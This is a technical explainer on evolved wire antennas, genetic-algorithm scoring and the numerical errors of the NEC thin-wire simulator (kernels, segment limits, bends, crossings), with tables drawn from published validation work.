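# Evolved wire antennas and the errors of thin-wire simulators

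## What is an evolved wire antenna, and how is it scored?

An evolved wire antenna is a radio antenna made of one or more pieces of metal wire, whose shape was found by a genetic algorithm, a computer search modelled on biological evolution. The algorithm starts with a population of random designs, keeps the best, combines and alters them, and repeats this over many generations. A simulator computes how each of the thousands of candidates along the way would perform, without anyone building them. Most of this work has used the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC), a family of simulation programs from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

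The method dates from the 1990s. Linden's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (1997), describes what Linden believed to be the first wire-only antenna optimised this way. Until then, engineers had mostly adjusted a few dimensions of a known type of antenna, which kept them to shapes that look as if they ought to work. Linden used household television aerials to show that other shapes can work too. People bend coat hangers and aluminium foil into strange arrangements, guided only by the picture, and sometimes get good reception. Engineers still evolve antennas. *ECLIPSE* (2026) presents a software library for evolving scientific instruments and tests it on an antenna, which is scored on its sensitivity in directions the user chooses.

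### What an antenna has to do

An antenna turns an electrical signal on a cable into radio waves when it transmits, and does the reverse when it receives. Ordinary antennas have the same directional properties both ways, so engineers can simulate an antenna transmitting to predict how it will receive.

*Gain* measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. It is the power density there, S, divided by the density that would result if the same input power P₀ spread evenly over a sphere of radius r:

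G = S / (P₀ / 4πr²)

Engineers usually express gain, G, on a logarithmic scale as 10 log₁₀ G, in units of dBi (decibels relative to an isotropic radiator). An isotropic radiator radiates equally in all directions, so its gain is 0 dBi everywhere. A drop of 3 dB halves the power. A half-wave dipole, which is a straight wire fed in the middle, reaches about 2 dBi in its strongest direction. One of the long Yagi antennas that Linden tested, which have a row of parallel rods like a rooftop television aerial, reached about 17 dBi.

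The *radiation pattern* is the gain plotted against direction. Some uses require one narrow beam, but a ground terminal for satellites needs nearly the same gain over the whole sky, so a dip of more than 5 to 10 dB is a serious fault.

*Input impedance* is the ratio of voltage to current at the point where the cable meets the antenna, in ohms. Standard coaxial cable has an impedance of 50 ohms, and if the antenna's impedance is different, part of the signal reflects back down the cable. The *voltage standing wave ratio* (VSWR) measures that reflection as the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest. A perfect match gives a VSWR of 1. A VSWR below 3 is adequate for many low-power uses, and designers aim for below 1.5 or 2 where power matters.

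In a wave with *circular polarisation*, the electric field rotates as the wave advances, either right-handed or left-handed, while in a linearly polarised wave it oscillates along a line. A right-hand circular antenna collects all the power of a right-handed wave, half that of a linear wave and none of a left-handed wave. Satellite links below about 3 GHz tend to use circular polarisation because the upper atmosphere rotates the polarisation of linear waves out of alignment with the receiving antenna.

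*Bandwidth* is the range of frequencies over which the antenna performs acceptably, as a percentage of the centre frequency. Linden calls 10% good for many applications and 20% very good. The *quality factor*, Q, is 2π times the energy stored in the fields around the antenna divided by the energy it loses in each cycle. For a simple resonant antenna, Q is roughly the inverse of the bandwidth, so a 10% bandwidth corresponds to a Q of about 10, and 1% to about 100. A small mistake in cutting the wire can move a high-Q antenna off its frequency altogether.

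### How the search works

Linden's teaching example is small enough to follow by hand. A straight wire half a wavelength long carries the signal, and a second, unconnected wire behind it acts as a reflector. The only unknowns are the reflector's length and the gap between the wires, and the score is the gain straight ahead.

The program encodes each design as a string of 14 binary digits, called genes, with seven for the length and seven for the gap. The program makes 20 strings at random, translates each into wires, simulates them with NEC, and ranks them by score. The best ten survive unchanged and are the only designs that can become parents, and the better ones are more likely to be picked. To make a child, the program cuts two parent strings at the same random point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. It then flips some of the children's digits (2.5% in this run), which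 can bring back values that the population has lost. The ten children replace the ten worst designs, and the cycle repeats.

In the run that Linden prints, the best of the first 20 designs had a gain of 5.40 dBi. By the twelfth generation, after 146 simulations, the search had reached 7.16 dBi with a reflector 0.504 wavelengths long and a gap of 0.141 wavelengths. Two other runs with the same settings got stuck at 5.95 and 6.78 dBi. Larger populations get stuck less often but need more simulations. With a population of 320, every run found the right answer, and a run took about 1,100 simulations on average to settle, compared with about 70 for a population of 20.

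Real problems have more unknowns. The crooked-wire genetic antenna is a chain of straight wires joined end to end, and its genes are the coordinates of the corners. The seven-wire version has 21 genes, the x, y and z coordinates of seven points inside a cube half a wavelength on a side. Each gene is five binary digits, so a design is a string of 105 digits, which allows about 4 × 10³¹ possible shapes.

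The aim was an even right-hand circular signal over the whole sky, except for the lowest 10 degrees above the horizon. NEC computed the gain in 1,188 directions, and the search program boiled these down to one figure:

Score = Σ (gain in each direction − average gain)²

Lower scores are better. Linden accepted scores up to about 800, a limit that corresponds to a typical departure of 0.8 dB from the average. Good shapes are rare. Of the 360,270 random shapes Linden scored, only 53 were below even 4,000.

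Under this formula alone, an antenna that radiated almost nothing, but equally little in every direction, would get a perfect score of zero. Linden therefore had the program replace any average gain below −10 dB with −10 dB, so a feeble antenna scored badly because its gain was far from that value. The formula also omits impedance and bandwidth. Linden concluded from the Yagi experiments that qualities left out of the score often turn out worse than the engineer would like, although the engineer sometimes gets lucky.

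### NEC as the scorer

The search program gives NEC one text file and gets another back. The input file has a line for each wire, with the coordinates of its two ends, its radius, and the number of *segments* into which NEC should divide it. A segment is a short, straight piece of wire, typically between a hundredth and a tenth of a wavelength long, and is the smallest unit for which NEC computes a current. A few more lines describe the ground, the point where the signal enters, the frequency, and the directions in which NEC should compute the gain. The input file for the seven-wire antenna has little more than a dozen lines.

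NEC calculates the current on every segment, then uses the currents to calculate the radiated field. Its output file gives the impedance at the feed point and a table of gain and polarisation for each direction. The search program extracts the values it needs, converts them where necessary (impedance into VSWR, for instance) and combines them into the score. Altshuler and Linden's patent on the method, *Process for the design of antennas using genetic algorithms*, likewise specifies a cost function that returns a single number for each trial.

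The usual choice was NEC-2, largely for practical reasons. It was in the public domain, source code included, so anyone could copy, recompile and change it. Linden had to change little, mainly removing the prompts for file names so that the program could run unattended. NEC-2 also had a good record of agreement with measurements. Its successor, NEC-3, could handle buried wires, but the US government judged it critical to the military and restricted access to it. NEC-4 also went only to approved recipients. The Air Force Institute of Technology had access, and *A Platform for Antenna Optimization with Numerical Electromagnetics Code Incorporated with Genetic Algorithms* (Pitzer, 2006) describes running much the same loop there with NEC-4. *The Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)* (Burke, Miller and Poggio, 2004) traces the program back to a small Californian firm that made dispensers for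 radar chaff in the 1960s and needed to predict the echo from its decoys. It dates the release of NEC-2 to 1980, while Linden gives 1981.

NEC-2 was also fast. On a 1997 desktop computer, it simulated an antenna of fewer than 100 segments in under 20 seconds. Speed mattered because Linden's search needed about 9,000 simulations for each acceptable crooked-wire antenna, which would take about two days at 20 seconds each.

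Linden's simulations put the antenna on an infinite metal ground plane, while the real one stood on a sheet 1.2 metres square. NEC-2 could model the actual sheet, but one accurate simulation took more than 24 hours, so 9,000 of them would have taken nearly 25 years. Measuring real antennas during evolution would take about as long, because somebody has to bend each wire to shape and test it, usually in a chamber lined with absorbing material. Even at one antenna a day, 9,000 would take some 25 years.

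Computers have become far faster since then, but a more demanding simulation can still make evolution slow. Rolla, Machtay and colleagues (2021), in *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity to Ultra-High Energy Neutrinos*, scored each antenna with a commercial simulator followed by a simulation of particles striking Antarctic ice. One generation of 50 designs took 12 hours at a supercomputing centre, so 31 generations took more than two weeks of computing, even though each antenna had just six genes.

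### When the number is wrong

Linden advised anyone short of computer time to consider a faster simulator, even if it was less accurate, because a genetic algorithm mostly needs the designs ranked correctly and does not need their exact performance. This is sensible as long as the simulator's errors do not change the ranking. For example, overstating every gain by 1 dB does not harm the search.

An error that depends on the antenna's shape, however, can change how designs rank. Suppose one design would deliver 7 dBi and another 6, but the simulator computes 9 for the second because of how its wires are arranged. The second design now ranks first and becomes a parent, and its children inherit the arrangement that produced the error. The algorithm can't correct this, because the simulator's output is its only information about performance. NEC comes with guidelines on which wire geometries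 it can handle, but a genetic algorithm will keep within them only if the programmer has built them into the genes or the score.

Linden describes how a model can give a misleadingly high gain if it treats wires as perfect conductors. A small antenna can then show very high gain by building up intense fields close to itself, a condition called supergain. In real wire, resistance would turn much of that energy into heat, but a search for gain alone would still reward the design. A suspiciously high figure can also be correct. The long Yagi had 17 dB of gain and worked as a real antenna, although a rule of thumb that Linden quotes would have limited it to about 10 dB.

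Linden's thesis warns that a search with poorly chosen genes can easily break the simulator's assumptions and arrive at designs that "simulate well but are not physically feasible". Linden had one of the earliest designs built and measured, partly to make sure that the search was not exploiting a weakness in NEC. Artificial intelligence researchers later named the general problem specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they count the exploitation of simulator bugs as one class of it.

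## How does NEC compute an antenna, and what does the thin-wire approximation leave out?

NEC starts from the fact that the electric field along the surface of a perfect conductor is zero. A transmitter's voltage creates a field at the antenna's feed point. Current flows in response and creates its own field all along the wire. The two fields must cancel everywhere along the surface. Most of NEC's computation goes into finding the current that makes them cancel. NEC then calculates impedance and gain from that current with fairly simple arithmetic.

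### The equation for the current

For a straight wire along the z axis, the condition is:

∫ I(z′) (∂²/∂z² + k²) K(z − z′) dz′ = −jωε E(z)

I(z′) is the unknown current at position z′, and E(z) is the field that the source applies at position z. The wavenumber k is 2π divided by the wavelength, ω is 2π times the frequency, ε is a constant of free space, and j is the square root of −1, used to keep track of phase. K is the *kernel*, the function that gives the effect at z of the current at z′. This is Pocklington's equation. It is an *integral equation*, meaning that the unknown is inside an integral, because the field at any point depends on the current everywhere on the antenna. For bent wires, NEC uses a version that also includes the wire's direction at each of the two points.

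Current on real metal flows over a surface and can go in any direction on it. Burke and Poggio (1981), in *Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)*, the theory manual for NEC-2, get from there to a single equation along the wire by making four assumptions, known together as the *thin-wire approximation*:

- Current flows along the wire and never around it.
- The current is the same all the way round the circumference.
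- A thin filament on the wire's axis can stand in for the current on its surface.
- The fields need to cancel only in the direction of the wire.

All four are reasonable if the radius is much smaller than both the wavelength and the length of the wire.

### Segments, junctions and free ends

A computer cannot solve for the current at infinitely many points, so NEC uses the *method of moments*, which cuts the structure into pieces and solves one linear equation per piece. The pieces are the segments. On segment number j, whose centre is at s_j, NEC assumes that the current has the form

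I(s) = A + B sin k(s − s_j) + C cos k(s − s_j)

where s is the distance along the wire. Currents on thin wires are roughly sinusoidal anyway, so a few such pieces fit them well, and there are exact formulas for most of the field that a sinusoidal current produces.

That leaves three constants per segment. Conditions at the segment's two ends fix two of them, and the program must solve for the third, which sets the overall strength. It builds these conditions into overlapping humps of current called *basis functions*, one for each segment. Each hump peaks on its own segment, spreads onto every segment connected to it, and falls smoothly to zero at the far ends of those segments. The sum of the humps satisfies the end conditions whatever strengths the program later gives them.

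At a *junction*, where the ends of two or more segments meet, the currents flowing in must add up to zero. NEC also needs a rule for how charge divides among the wires there. The charge per unit length at any point is proportional to the slope of the current, ∂I/∂s, and NEC-2 sets that slope on each wire to

∂I/∂s = Q / [ln(2/ka) − 0.5772]

where a is the radius of the wire and Q is the same for every wire at the junction. Thicker wires therefore get more charge per unit length. Radius is the only property of the wire in the formula. The angle between the wires does not appear, and Burke and Poggio acknowledge that the rule neglects local coupling. Two equal wires that meet at 10 degrees get the same even split as two wires in a straight line, although charges in so narrow a fork would repel each other strongly. Evolved antennas, with their arbitrary corners, depend on this rule more than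 a straight dipole does.

At the free end of a wire of finite thickness, the current is not quite zero because a little flows onto the flat end cap. NEC-2 also has a formula for this, which for a thin wire amounts to lengthening the wire by half its radius. Where a wire meets a perfectly conducting ground, the program treats it as joined to its mirror image below the surface.

NEC's forerunner, AMP, extrapolated the current to the centres of neighbouring segments, which left jumps in current and charge and often gave inaccurate results where several wires with segments of different lengths met. The newer conditions at segment ends removed those jumps, but they apply only where NEC treats the ends as connected. According to *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, a chapter of the NEC-2 user's guide, the gap between two ends must be less than about a thousandth of the length of the shortest segment.

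### Match points and the matrix

With one unknown per segment, NEC needs one equation per segment. It gets them by requiring the fields to cancel at a single *match point* in the middle of each segment. First the program takes each basis function at unit strength and computes the field that it produces, along the wire, at every match point. These numbers form a square matrix, G. A second list, E, holds the field that the source applies at each match point. For a voltage V on a feed segment of length Δ, the entry is V/Δ at that segment and zero everywhere else. The unknown strengths, A, then satisfy

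G A = E

The program solves this by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school algebra for two or three simultaneous equations. A model with N segments gives a matrix with N² entries, and factoring it takes about N³/3 multiplications. For 100 segments, that is 10,000 entries and about 330,000 multiplications. Doubling the number of segments multiplies the number of multiplications by eight. Filling and solving the matrix often take over 90% of the running time, so there is good reason to use as few segments as possible in a search that needs thousands of simulations.

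NEC enforces the condition only at the match points. Between them, the fields may not cancel, and NEC doesn't check whether they do. On a smooth straight wire the leftover field is small, because the true current is close to the assumed form. A corner always falls at the end of a segment, half a segment away from the nearest match point.

### From current to impedance and gain

NEC calculates the input impedance by dividing the feed voltage, V, by the current at the centre of the feed segment. The actual voltage isn't guaranteed to be V, because the program sets the field at only one point and the voltage depends on the field along the whole gap. Burke and Poggio found that if the neighbouring segments have the same length, the field is nearly constant over the feed segment and drops sharply at its ends, as the model requires. If the lengths differ, the actual voltage can differ from V, which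 makes the calculated impedance wrong. NEC-2 offers a second source model, based on a sudden change in the slope of the current, which is less sensitive to this problem but still needs the segments on the two sides of the feed to have equal lengths and radii.

To get the radiation pattern, NEC adds up the fields of all the segments at a great distance. From far enough away, every part of the antenna is practically equally distant, so only the differences in phase matter, and the sum has an exact formula. To turn this into gain, NEC also needs the input power, which it computes as

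P_in = ½ Re(V I*)

where I is the current at the feed and the asterisk reverses the sign of its imaginary part. The formula for P_in uses the current at one place only. If the computed feed current is in phase with the voltage but 20% too small, P_in is 20% too small and the gain comes out 25%, or about 1 dB, too high in every direction at once, even if the shape of the pattern is perfect. NEC-2 also offers *directive gain*, which compares the radiation with the total power radiated. But it finds that total by subtracting resistive losses from P_in, so the same error carries over.

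One partial check on the result is to compare the antenna's computed receiving and transmitting patterns. They should match, but NEC's solution does not guarantee this, because it represents the current with smooth humps and tests the field only at points. Burke and Poggio therefore treat a large difference between the two patterns as a sign of an inaccurate solution, possibly from segments that are too long.

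### The exact kernel and the reduced kernel

The third assumption, the filament on the axis, determines the kernel. For current that really flows on the surface of a round wire, the kernel is an average over the circumference:

K_exact = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−jkR)/(4πR) dφ,  R² = (z − z′)² + 4a² sin²(φ/2)

with φ running from 0 to 2π. R is the distance between two points on the surface, and 2a sin(φ/2) is the part of it that goes straight across the wire. For a straight tube with the same excitation all the way round, this kernel involves no approximation. NEC-2 normally uses the *reduced* kernel instead, which its manuals call the thin-wire kernel:

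K_reduced = exp(−jkR)/(4πR),  R² = (z − z′)² + a²

*Differences Between NEC-2, NEC-1, and AMP2* explains that the filament lies on the wire's axis and the match points lie on its surface, so they are always at least one radius apart and there is nothing to average.

The kernels differ most at z = z′. In the exact one, R shrinks to zero as φ does, and the average becomes infinite. It does so slowly. According to *Currents on Linear Antennas*, a textbook chapter on these equations, the growth is logarithmic, which in the notation used here means

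K_exact ≈ (1/4π²a) ln(8a / |z − z′|)

A function like this still has a finite integral, but computing it numerically requires care. Voronovich, Johnston and Lataitis, in *On equations for bent thin-wire antennas*, list handling the singularity among the practical difficulties of Pocklington's equation. The reduced kernel avoids this problem because it is finite at z = z′, where it equals exp(−jka)/(4πa).

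Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *Approximations for Terms Related to the Kernel in Thin-Wire Integral Equations* (1977) integrates the kernels over a single segment, as seen from its own centre, which shows how much error the substitution introduces. For a segment of length Δ and radius a, in the static limit, where the wavelength is very long compared with the segment, and without the factor 1/4π, the reduced kernel gives 2 arcsinh(Δ/2a). The exact kernel gives the average over φ of 2 arcsinh[Δ/(4a sin(φ/2))]. The table below gives the values for a slender segment, ten times as long as its radius, and a stubby one, as long as its radius. The last row is for NEC's extended kernel.

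| Kernel | Δ/a = 10 | Δ/a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.643 | 1.197 |
| Reduced | 4.625 | 0.962 |
| Extended | 4.644 | 1.141 |

The integral of the reduced kernel is 0.4% too low on the slender segment and 20% too low on the stubby one. This integral measures how strongly a segment acts on itself, so the error goes into the diagonal entries of the matrix, which are usually the largest.

In *Difficulties Encountered When Attempting to Validate Thin-Wire Formulations for Linear Dipole Antennas*, Peterson finds that NEC's reduced kernel gives good input impedances over a wide range of wire radii and segment sizes, even though it misses the true kernel's infinity and is a poor approximation to it. Peterson explains that using the reduced kernel often comes close to solving a different, legitimate problem. The field is also zero inside a closed conductor, so one can put the current on the surface,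 where it actually flows, and require the field to vanish on the axis. Every point on a ring of the surface is then at a distance √((z − z′)² + a²) from a point on the axis, which is the R of the reduced kernel. On this view, NEC swaps the locations of the current and the match points, which makes little difference for a long thin wire.

### The extended kernel

For thicker wires, NEC-2 has an optional *extended* kernel. It puts the current back on the surface as a uniform tube and writes the average around the tube as a series in powers of a². The first term of the series is the reduced kernel. The extended kernel keeps the second term as well and drops the rest:

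K_extended = [1 − (a²/4)(∂²/∂z² + k²)] K_reduced

At z = z′ on a thin wire, the extra term raises the kernel by about a quarter. The kernel is still finite there, so it still lacks the singularity, but its integral over the stubby segment is now only 5% too low. Burke and Poggio put the field error below 1% for Δ/a above 8 with the ordinary kernel and above 2 with the extended kernel.

The choice of kernel can affect the computed impedance much more than the gain. *Appreciating EK*, named after the command that turns on the extended kernel, compares NEC-2 results for one antenna with and without it. At 450 MHz, the extended kernel changed the gain from 9.64 to 9.55 dBi and the impedance from 42.7 − j6.6 to 49.4 − j7.2 ohms.

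The extended kernel does not help at bends. Part of the field NEC computes for a segment comes from the segment's two ends. Along a straight wire, the contribution from the end of one segment cancels the contribution from the start of the next. The ordinary kernel treats both sides of a corner the same way, because a filament is continuous around it. Two tubes that meet at an angle don't join up all the way round, and Burke and Poggio found that using the extended kernel there made the solution less accurate. NEC-2 therefore uses the ordinary kernel at every bend and change of radius, and the extended one only at free ends and where two segments meet in a straight line. Every corner the genetic algorithm places in a crooked-wire antenna is a bend, so the extended kernel is unavailable there.

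### Why shorter segments can make the answer worse

Dividing a structure into smaller pieces normally makes a simulation more accurate. This holds with the exact kernel, but only up to a point with the reduced kernel.

*Currents on Linear Antennas* solves Hallén's equation, a form of Pocklington's equation with the derivatives removed, for a half-wave dipole with a radius of 0.005 wavelengths. It uses 101 segments and then 201, which makes Δ/a about 1 and then about 0.5. The exact kernel gives a smooth current, but with the reduced kernel the current oscillates wildly near the feed and the ends. As the number of segments grows, the part of the feed current in phase with the voltage settles to a steady value with either kernel. The out-of-phase part settles with the exact kernel but diverges with the reduced one, and the two kernels agree well on it only up to about 60 segments. These calculations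 used rectangular pulses of current, and NEC's basis functions gave results that agreed with them to within about 1%.

Fikioris and Wu (2001), in *On the application of numerical methods to Hallén's equation*, traced the oscillations to the equation itself, which has no solution when it contains the reduced kernel, and not to rounding errors in the computer. For a voltage applied at a single point in the middle of the wire, Hallén's equation requires the integral of kernel times current to equal a function that contains sin k|z|, which has a kink at z = 0. As Fikioris (2005) points out in *On the Solvability and Application of Numerical Methods*, the exact kernel is singular while the reduced one is differentiable. The integral can have a kink if the kernel is singular, but with the reduced kernel it is smooth for every current, so no current satisfies the equation.

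A computer will still return an answer, because a finite set of linear equations generally has a solution even if the equation behind it has none. The reduced kernel blurs the current in that answer's equations. The match points are a distance a from the filament, and at that distance the effect of a current ripple with spatial frequency ζ is weakened by a factor of about exp(−aζ), so ripples much shorter than a have almost no effect. Solving for the current reverses this and multiplies the same ripple by about exp(aζ). The finest ripple that segments of length Δ can represent changes sign from each segment to the next, so its ζ is π/Δ and the factor is exp(πa/Δ). That is about 23 when the segment is as long as the radius, 535 when it is half as long, and nearly 290,000 when it is a quarter as long.

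In *On the Application of Numerical Methods to Hallén's Equation*, Mystilidis, Papakanellos and colleagues (2020) extend the 2001 analysis to antennas in conducting surroundings such as damp soil, and the same factor appears in their formula for the current near the feed. They tried a half-wave antenna with 401 pulses, each less than a fifth as long as the radius. The imaginary part of the computed current was −266 amperes per volt at the feed, +257 on the next segment and −233 on the one after. A half-wave dipole in air draws about a hundredth of an ampere per volt. The soil had almost no effect on these oscillations. The current computed with the extended kernel also oscillated, but less strongly.

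Other ways of representing the current have the same limit. Fikioris and Michalopoulou (2009), in *On the Use of Entire-Domain Basis Functions in Galerkin Methods*, replaced segments with cosine waves that span the whole antenna. Oscillations appeared once the number of waves exceeded roughly 0.6 times the half-length divided by the radius, where the finest wave changes sign about every 1.7 radii. They checked their results with several numerical routines and concluded that the oscillations would appear even on a computer with unlimited precision. Davies, Rynne and Zubik-Kowal (2002), in *The time domain integral equation for a straight thin-wire antenna*, found a similar defect in the equation for signals that vary in time.

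Mathematicians call such a problem *ill-posed*. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution, and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. The proofs apply to straight wires with idealised sources. They do not carry over directly to NEC, which solves Pocklington's equation for bent wires and spreads its source over one segment. However, Fikioris and Michalopoulou got very similar oscillations from Pocklington's equation, and they name NEC among the programs that use the reduced kernel. The NEC-2 guidelines also warn of such spurious oscillations near free ends, voltage sources and lumped loads when Δ/a is small.

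This error affects some results more than others. Mystilidis and colleagues note that the field oscillates only within one radius of the axis. Outside the wire, it closely resembles the field of the correct current, because the fields of neighbouring segments with opposite currents cancel at a distance. *Alleviating Oscillatory Approximate-Kernel Solutions for Cylindrical Antennas Embedded in a Conducting Medium* (2020) therefore computes the magnetic field one radius from the filament and derives a smooth current from it. On a straight wire in air, a badly wrong current can still give a believable radiation pattern, and the error is mainly in the reactance, the out-of-phase part of the impedance. A search that scores only the pattern is less affected by this error than one that also scores VSWR, which depends on the reactance.

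### What a filament cannot represent

Some of NEC's omissions would remain even with the exact kernel, because they come from the first two assumptions. NEC leaves out current that flows around a wire, and it spreads the current along a wire evenly around the circumference. Real current crowds to one side when two thick wires run close together, because each disturbs the other's surface unevenly, and it crowds to the inside of a tight bend. According to the guidelines, the approximation is safe when the circumference is much smaller than the wavelength, but its safety also depends on how strongly the surrounding fields tend to drive current around the wire. A radius that is harmless in an isolated dipole may therefore cause errors in a tangle of wires.

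The other omission is contact between wires that cross. In NEC, current passes from one wire to another only where the ends of segments meet. If two wires cross anywhere else, the program still computes the effect of each one's field on the other, but no current passes between them, whereas real bare wires would touch and conduct. A genetic algorithm that places the corners of a crooked-wire antenna freely can fold it so that one wire runs through another. NEC would still score that design, but nobody could make the antenna it simulated out of bare wire.

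## Which wire shapes does NEC get wrong, and how does the error show?

NEC-2 checks very little of the geometry it receives. The *Error Messages* chapter of its user's guide lists 46 messages, mostly about mistyped input or full memory. The program stops if a segment has zero length or zero radius, or if a model with a ground plane has a segment lying in it or extending below it. If two segments coincide, the matrix becomes nearly impossible to solve, and the program reports this but continues. No message covers a segment that is too long, too short or too thick, an angle that is too sharp, or wires that cross. In those cases, NEC-2 returns an impedance and a gain table that look like any others.

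Users therefore have to apply the validity rules themselves. The table gives the limits for segment length Δ, wire radius a and wavelength λ. Most come from *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, but the advice on parallel wires and unequal radii is based more on tests by later users.

| Geometry | Limit | What NEC-2 does outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long segments | Δ below about 0.1λ, or 0.05λ in critical regions | Returns a number |
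| Short segments | Δ above about 0.001λ | Returns a number (stops at zero) |
| Thick segments, ordinary kernel | Δ/a above about 8 for 1% field error; usable currents down to about 2 | Returns a number |
| Thick segments, extended kernel | Δ/a above about 2 for 1% field error; usable currents down to about 0.5 | Returns a number |
| Radius | 2πa/λ much less than 1 | Returns a number (stops at zero) |
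| Bends and acute angles | No match point inside another wire | Returns a number |
| Crossing wires | Contact only at segment ends | Returns a number, with the wires unconnected |
| Gap between wire ends | More than about 0.001 of the shortest segment | Returns a number, with the ends joined |
| Close parallel wires | Segments aligned, wires several diameters apart | Returns a number (prints a message if segments coincide) |
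| Junctions | Equal radii; at most 30 segments | Returns a number for unequal radii; prints an error above 30 segments |

### Segment length

NEC solves for one current strength per segment, so the segment length sets the finest detail it can resolve. *NEC and ESP codes* (Peng, Balanis and Barber, 1993) gives guidelines for NEC and another method-of-moments program. According to Linden's summary, they allow segments as long as 0.2λ where the current is weak and varies smoothly. URE's *Notes on antenna simulation using NEC-2* (2012), a compilation from the magazine of the Spanish amateur radio union, recommends at least eight to ten segments per half wavelength. With fewer segments, the error is largest in the input impedance.

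The lower limit on segment length comes from computer arithmetic. NEC represents the current on a segment as a constant plus a sine and a cosine. Over a segment 0.001λ long, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.999995, so it is almost constant, and a computer that stores seven digits has about two left to distinguish it from the constant term. According to Linden, Peng and colleagues also put the limit at 0.001λ but warned of trouble with circulating currents in segments shorter than 0.004λ. Some manuals that URE consulted allow segments as short as 0.0001λ.

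NEC also makes errors with small closed loops. The *NEC-5 Validation Manual* (Burke, 2019) explains why, using NEC-4, which also enforces its equation only at match points. When a small loop lies near a driven antenna, the field from the antenna's charges pushes current in opposite directions in different parts of the loop, and these contributions should cancel exactly. They do not quite cancel in NEC because it samples the field at only one point per segment. The remainder acts as a voltage in the loop and drives a current that grows as the frequency falls, although the true current shrinks to zero.

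In his column *Within the Lines*, Cebik advises against using NEC-2 for loops with a circumference under about 0.1λ. URE sets the limit at 0.05λ and warns that the computed input impedance of a smaller loop can be zero or negative. Because gain is calculated relative to input power, a resistance that is wrongly close to zero can produce an enormous gain.

### Thick wires

When the ratio of segment length to wire radius, Δ/a, is small, the ordinary kernel underestimates a segment's effect on itself, and the computed current can oscillate. Published minimums for Δ/a differ. The sources that URE compiled set the minimum segment length at one, two or four wire diameters (Δ/a of 2, 4 or 8). Linden's thesis lists a Δ/a of 2 for 1% accuracy and 0.5 for reasonable results, but in the NEC-2 guidelines Linden's figures apply only to the extended kernel, which the program does not use at bends.

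*Appreciating EK* shows how the error grows as the wire gets thicker. It models a straight dipole with nine segments and a square loop with 11 segments per side, both at 300 MHz, varying only the wire thickness. The table gives gain in dBi and impedance in ohms. The true values also change with thickness, so the comparison is between programs at the same thickness.

| Antenna | Δ/a | NEC-2, ordinary kernel | NEC-2, extended kernel | NEC-4 |
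|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole | 4 | 2.20; 97 + j32 | 2.20; 95 + j30 | 2.20; 96 + j30 |
| Dipole | 2 | 2.27; 114 + j9 | 2.27; 102 + j12 | 2.26; 102 + j5 |
| Dipole | 1 | 2.43; 54 − j58 | 2.47; 86 − j32 | 2.38; 52 − j46 |
| Loop | 4 | 3.25; 105 − j86 | 3.25; 105 − j86 | 3.28; 103 − j92 |
| Loop | 2 | 3.20; 87 − j92 | 3.16; 93 − j91 | 3.31; 81 − j102 |
| Loop | 1 | 3.11; 43 − j78 | 2.58; 81 − j81 | 3.32; 38 − j81 |

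At Δ/a = 2, the three gains for the dipole agree to 0.01 dB, but the resistance from the ordinary kernel is 12% higher than the other two. At Δ/a = 1, the resistances range from 52 to 86 ohms, and the results don't show which is right. The extended kernel helps with the dipole down to about Δ/a = 2, but it moves the loop's resistance further from NEC-4's at every thickness shown.

NEC also fails at longer segment lengths on bent wires than on straight ones. Burke used the reduced kernel in NEC-4 and its successor, NEC-5, to model a half-wave dipole with a radius of 0.01λ and a square loop of the same wire with sides of 0.1λ. The dipole's results blew up only when the ratio of segment length to wire radius (Δ/a) fell below about 0.16, but the loop's failed below about 1, where many segments at the corners lie inside others.

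If the segment length Δ must be below 0.1λ and above 8a, then the wire's radius a must be below 0.0125λ, which keeps its circumference below 8% of the wavelength. A wire of 1 mm radius can have segments of 8 to 100 mm at 300 MHz, but only 8 to 10 mm at 3 GHz. A piece of that wire shorter than 8 mm breaks the 1% rule however the user divides it.

The separate limit on radius exists because NEC leaves out current that flows around the wire. *Appreciating EK* gives the example of Yagi antennas, whose rods need a different length when they are fixed to a metal boom or mounted very close to one. Builders allow for this, but in NEC-2 and NEC-4 the boom has no effect on the rods, probably because the real effect depends on currents around the circumference.

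### Bends and acute angles

NEC-2 accepts any angle between two wires, but according to the guidelines, severe error can occur if the centre of one segment, where the match point is, falls within the radius of another. The program then tests the field inside the other conductor.

Trigonometry gives the limit for two wires of the same radius. The match point nearest the corner is Δ/2 away from it. If the wires meet at an angle θ of 90 degrees or less, the match point's distance from the axis of the other wire is (Δ/2) sin θ. It lies outside that wire only if

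Δ/a > 2 / sin θ

Cebik, in *State of the Art?*, recommends a larger margin, keeping the overlap between the two wires out of the middle third of each segment. The overlap extends a distance a / tan(θ/2) from the corner, so this requires

Δ/a > 3 / tan(θ/2)

| Angle between the wires | Minimum Δ/a to keep the match point outside | Minimum Δ/a to keep the middle third clear |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2.0 | 3.0 |
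| 45° | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 30° | 4.0 | 11 |
| 10° | 12 | 34 |

A model that satisfies Δ/a > 8 everywhere can still fail at a sharp corner. Shortening the segments makes this worse, because it brings the match point closer to the corner. According to the guidelines, the computed current near a sharp corner is unreliable even without overlap, although the current further away may be accurate.

In *Warnings and Errors*, Cebik tested two wires, each 25 cm long and 6 mm in radius, that met at about 3 degrees. Four match points on each wire lay inside the other. NEC-4, which has a geometry checker that NEC-2 lacks, printed a warning for each point. Cebik then moved the end of one wire 7 mm sideways so that the two no longer met. Their surfaces still overlapped near that end, but the warnings disappeared. A check on the power balance, described below, showed that the gain was now nearly 0.3 dB too low.

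### Crossings and near misses

NEC-2 also runs a model in which two wires cross in the middle of a segment and prints no message, as Cebik confirmed with a simple cross. NEC-4 reports an error. NEC-2's result applies only to insulated wires. If the wires are bare, the error can go in either direction, and its size depends on how much current would pass through the contact.

Wires can also overlap without their axes crossing. If two wires of 6 mm radius pass with their axes 10 mm apart, they overlap by 2 mm. NEC-4 prints a warning for this, but NEC-2 does not. Cebik recommends leaving several wire diameters between wires that cross.

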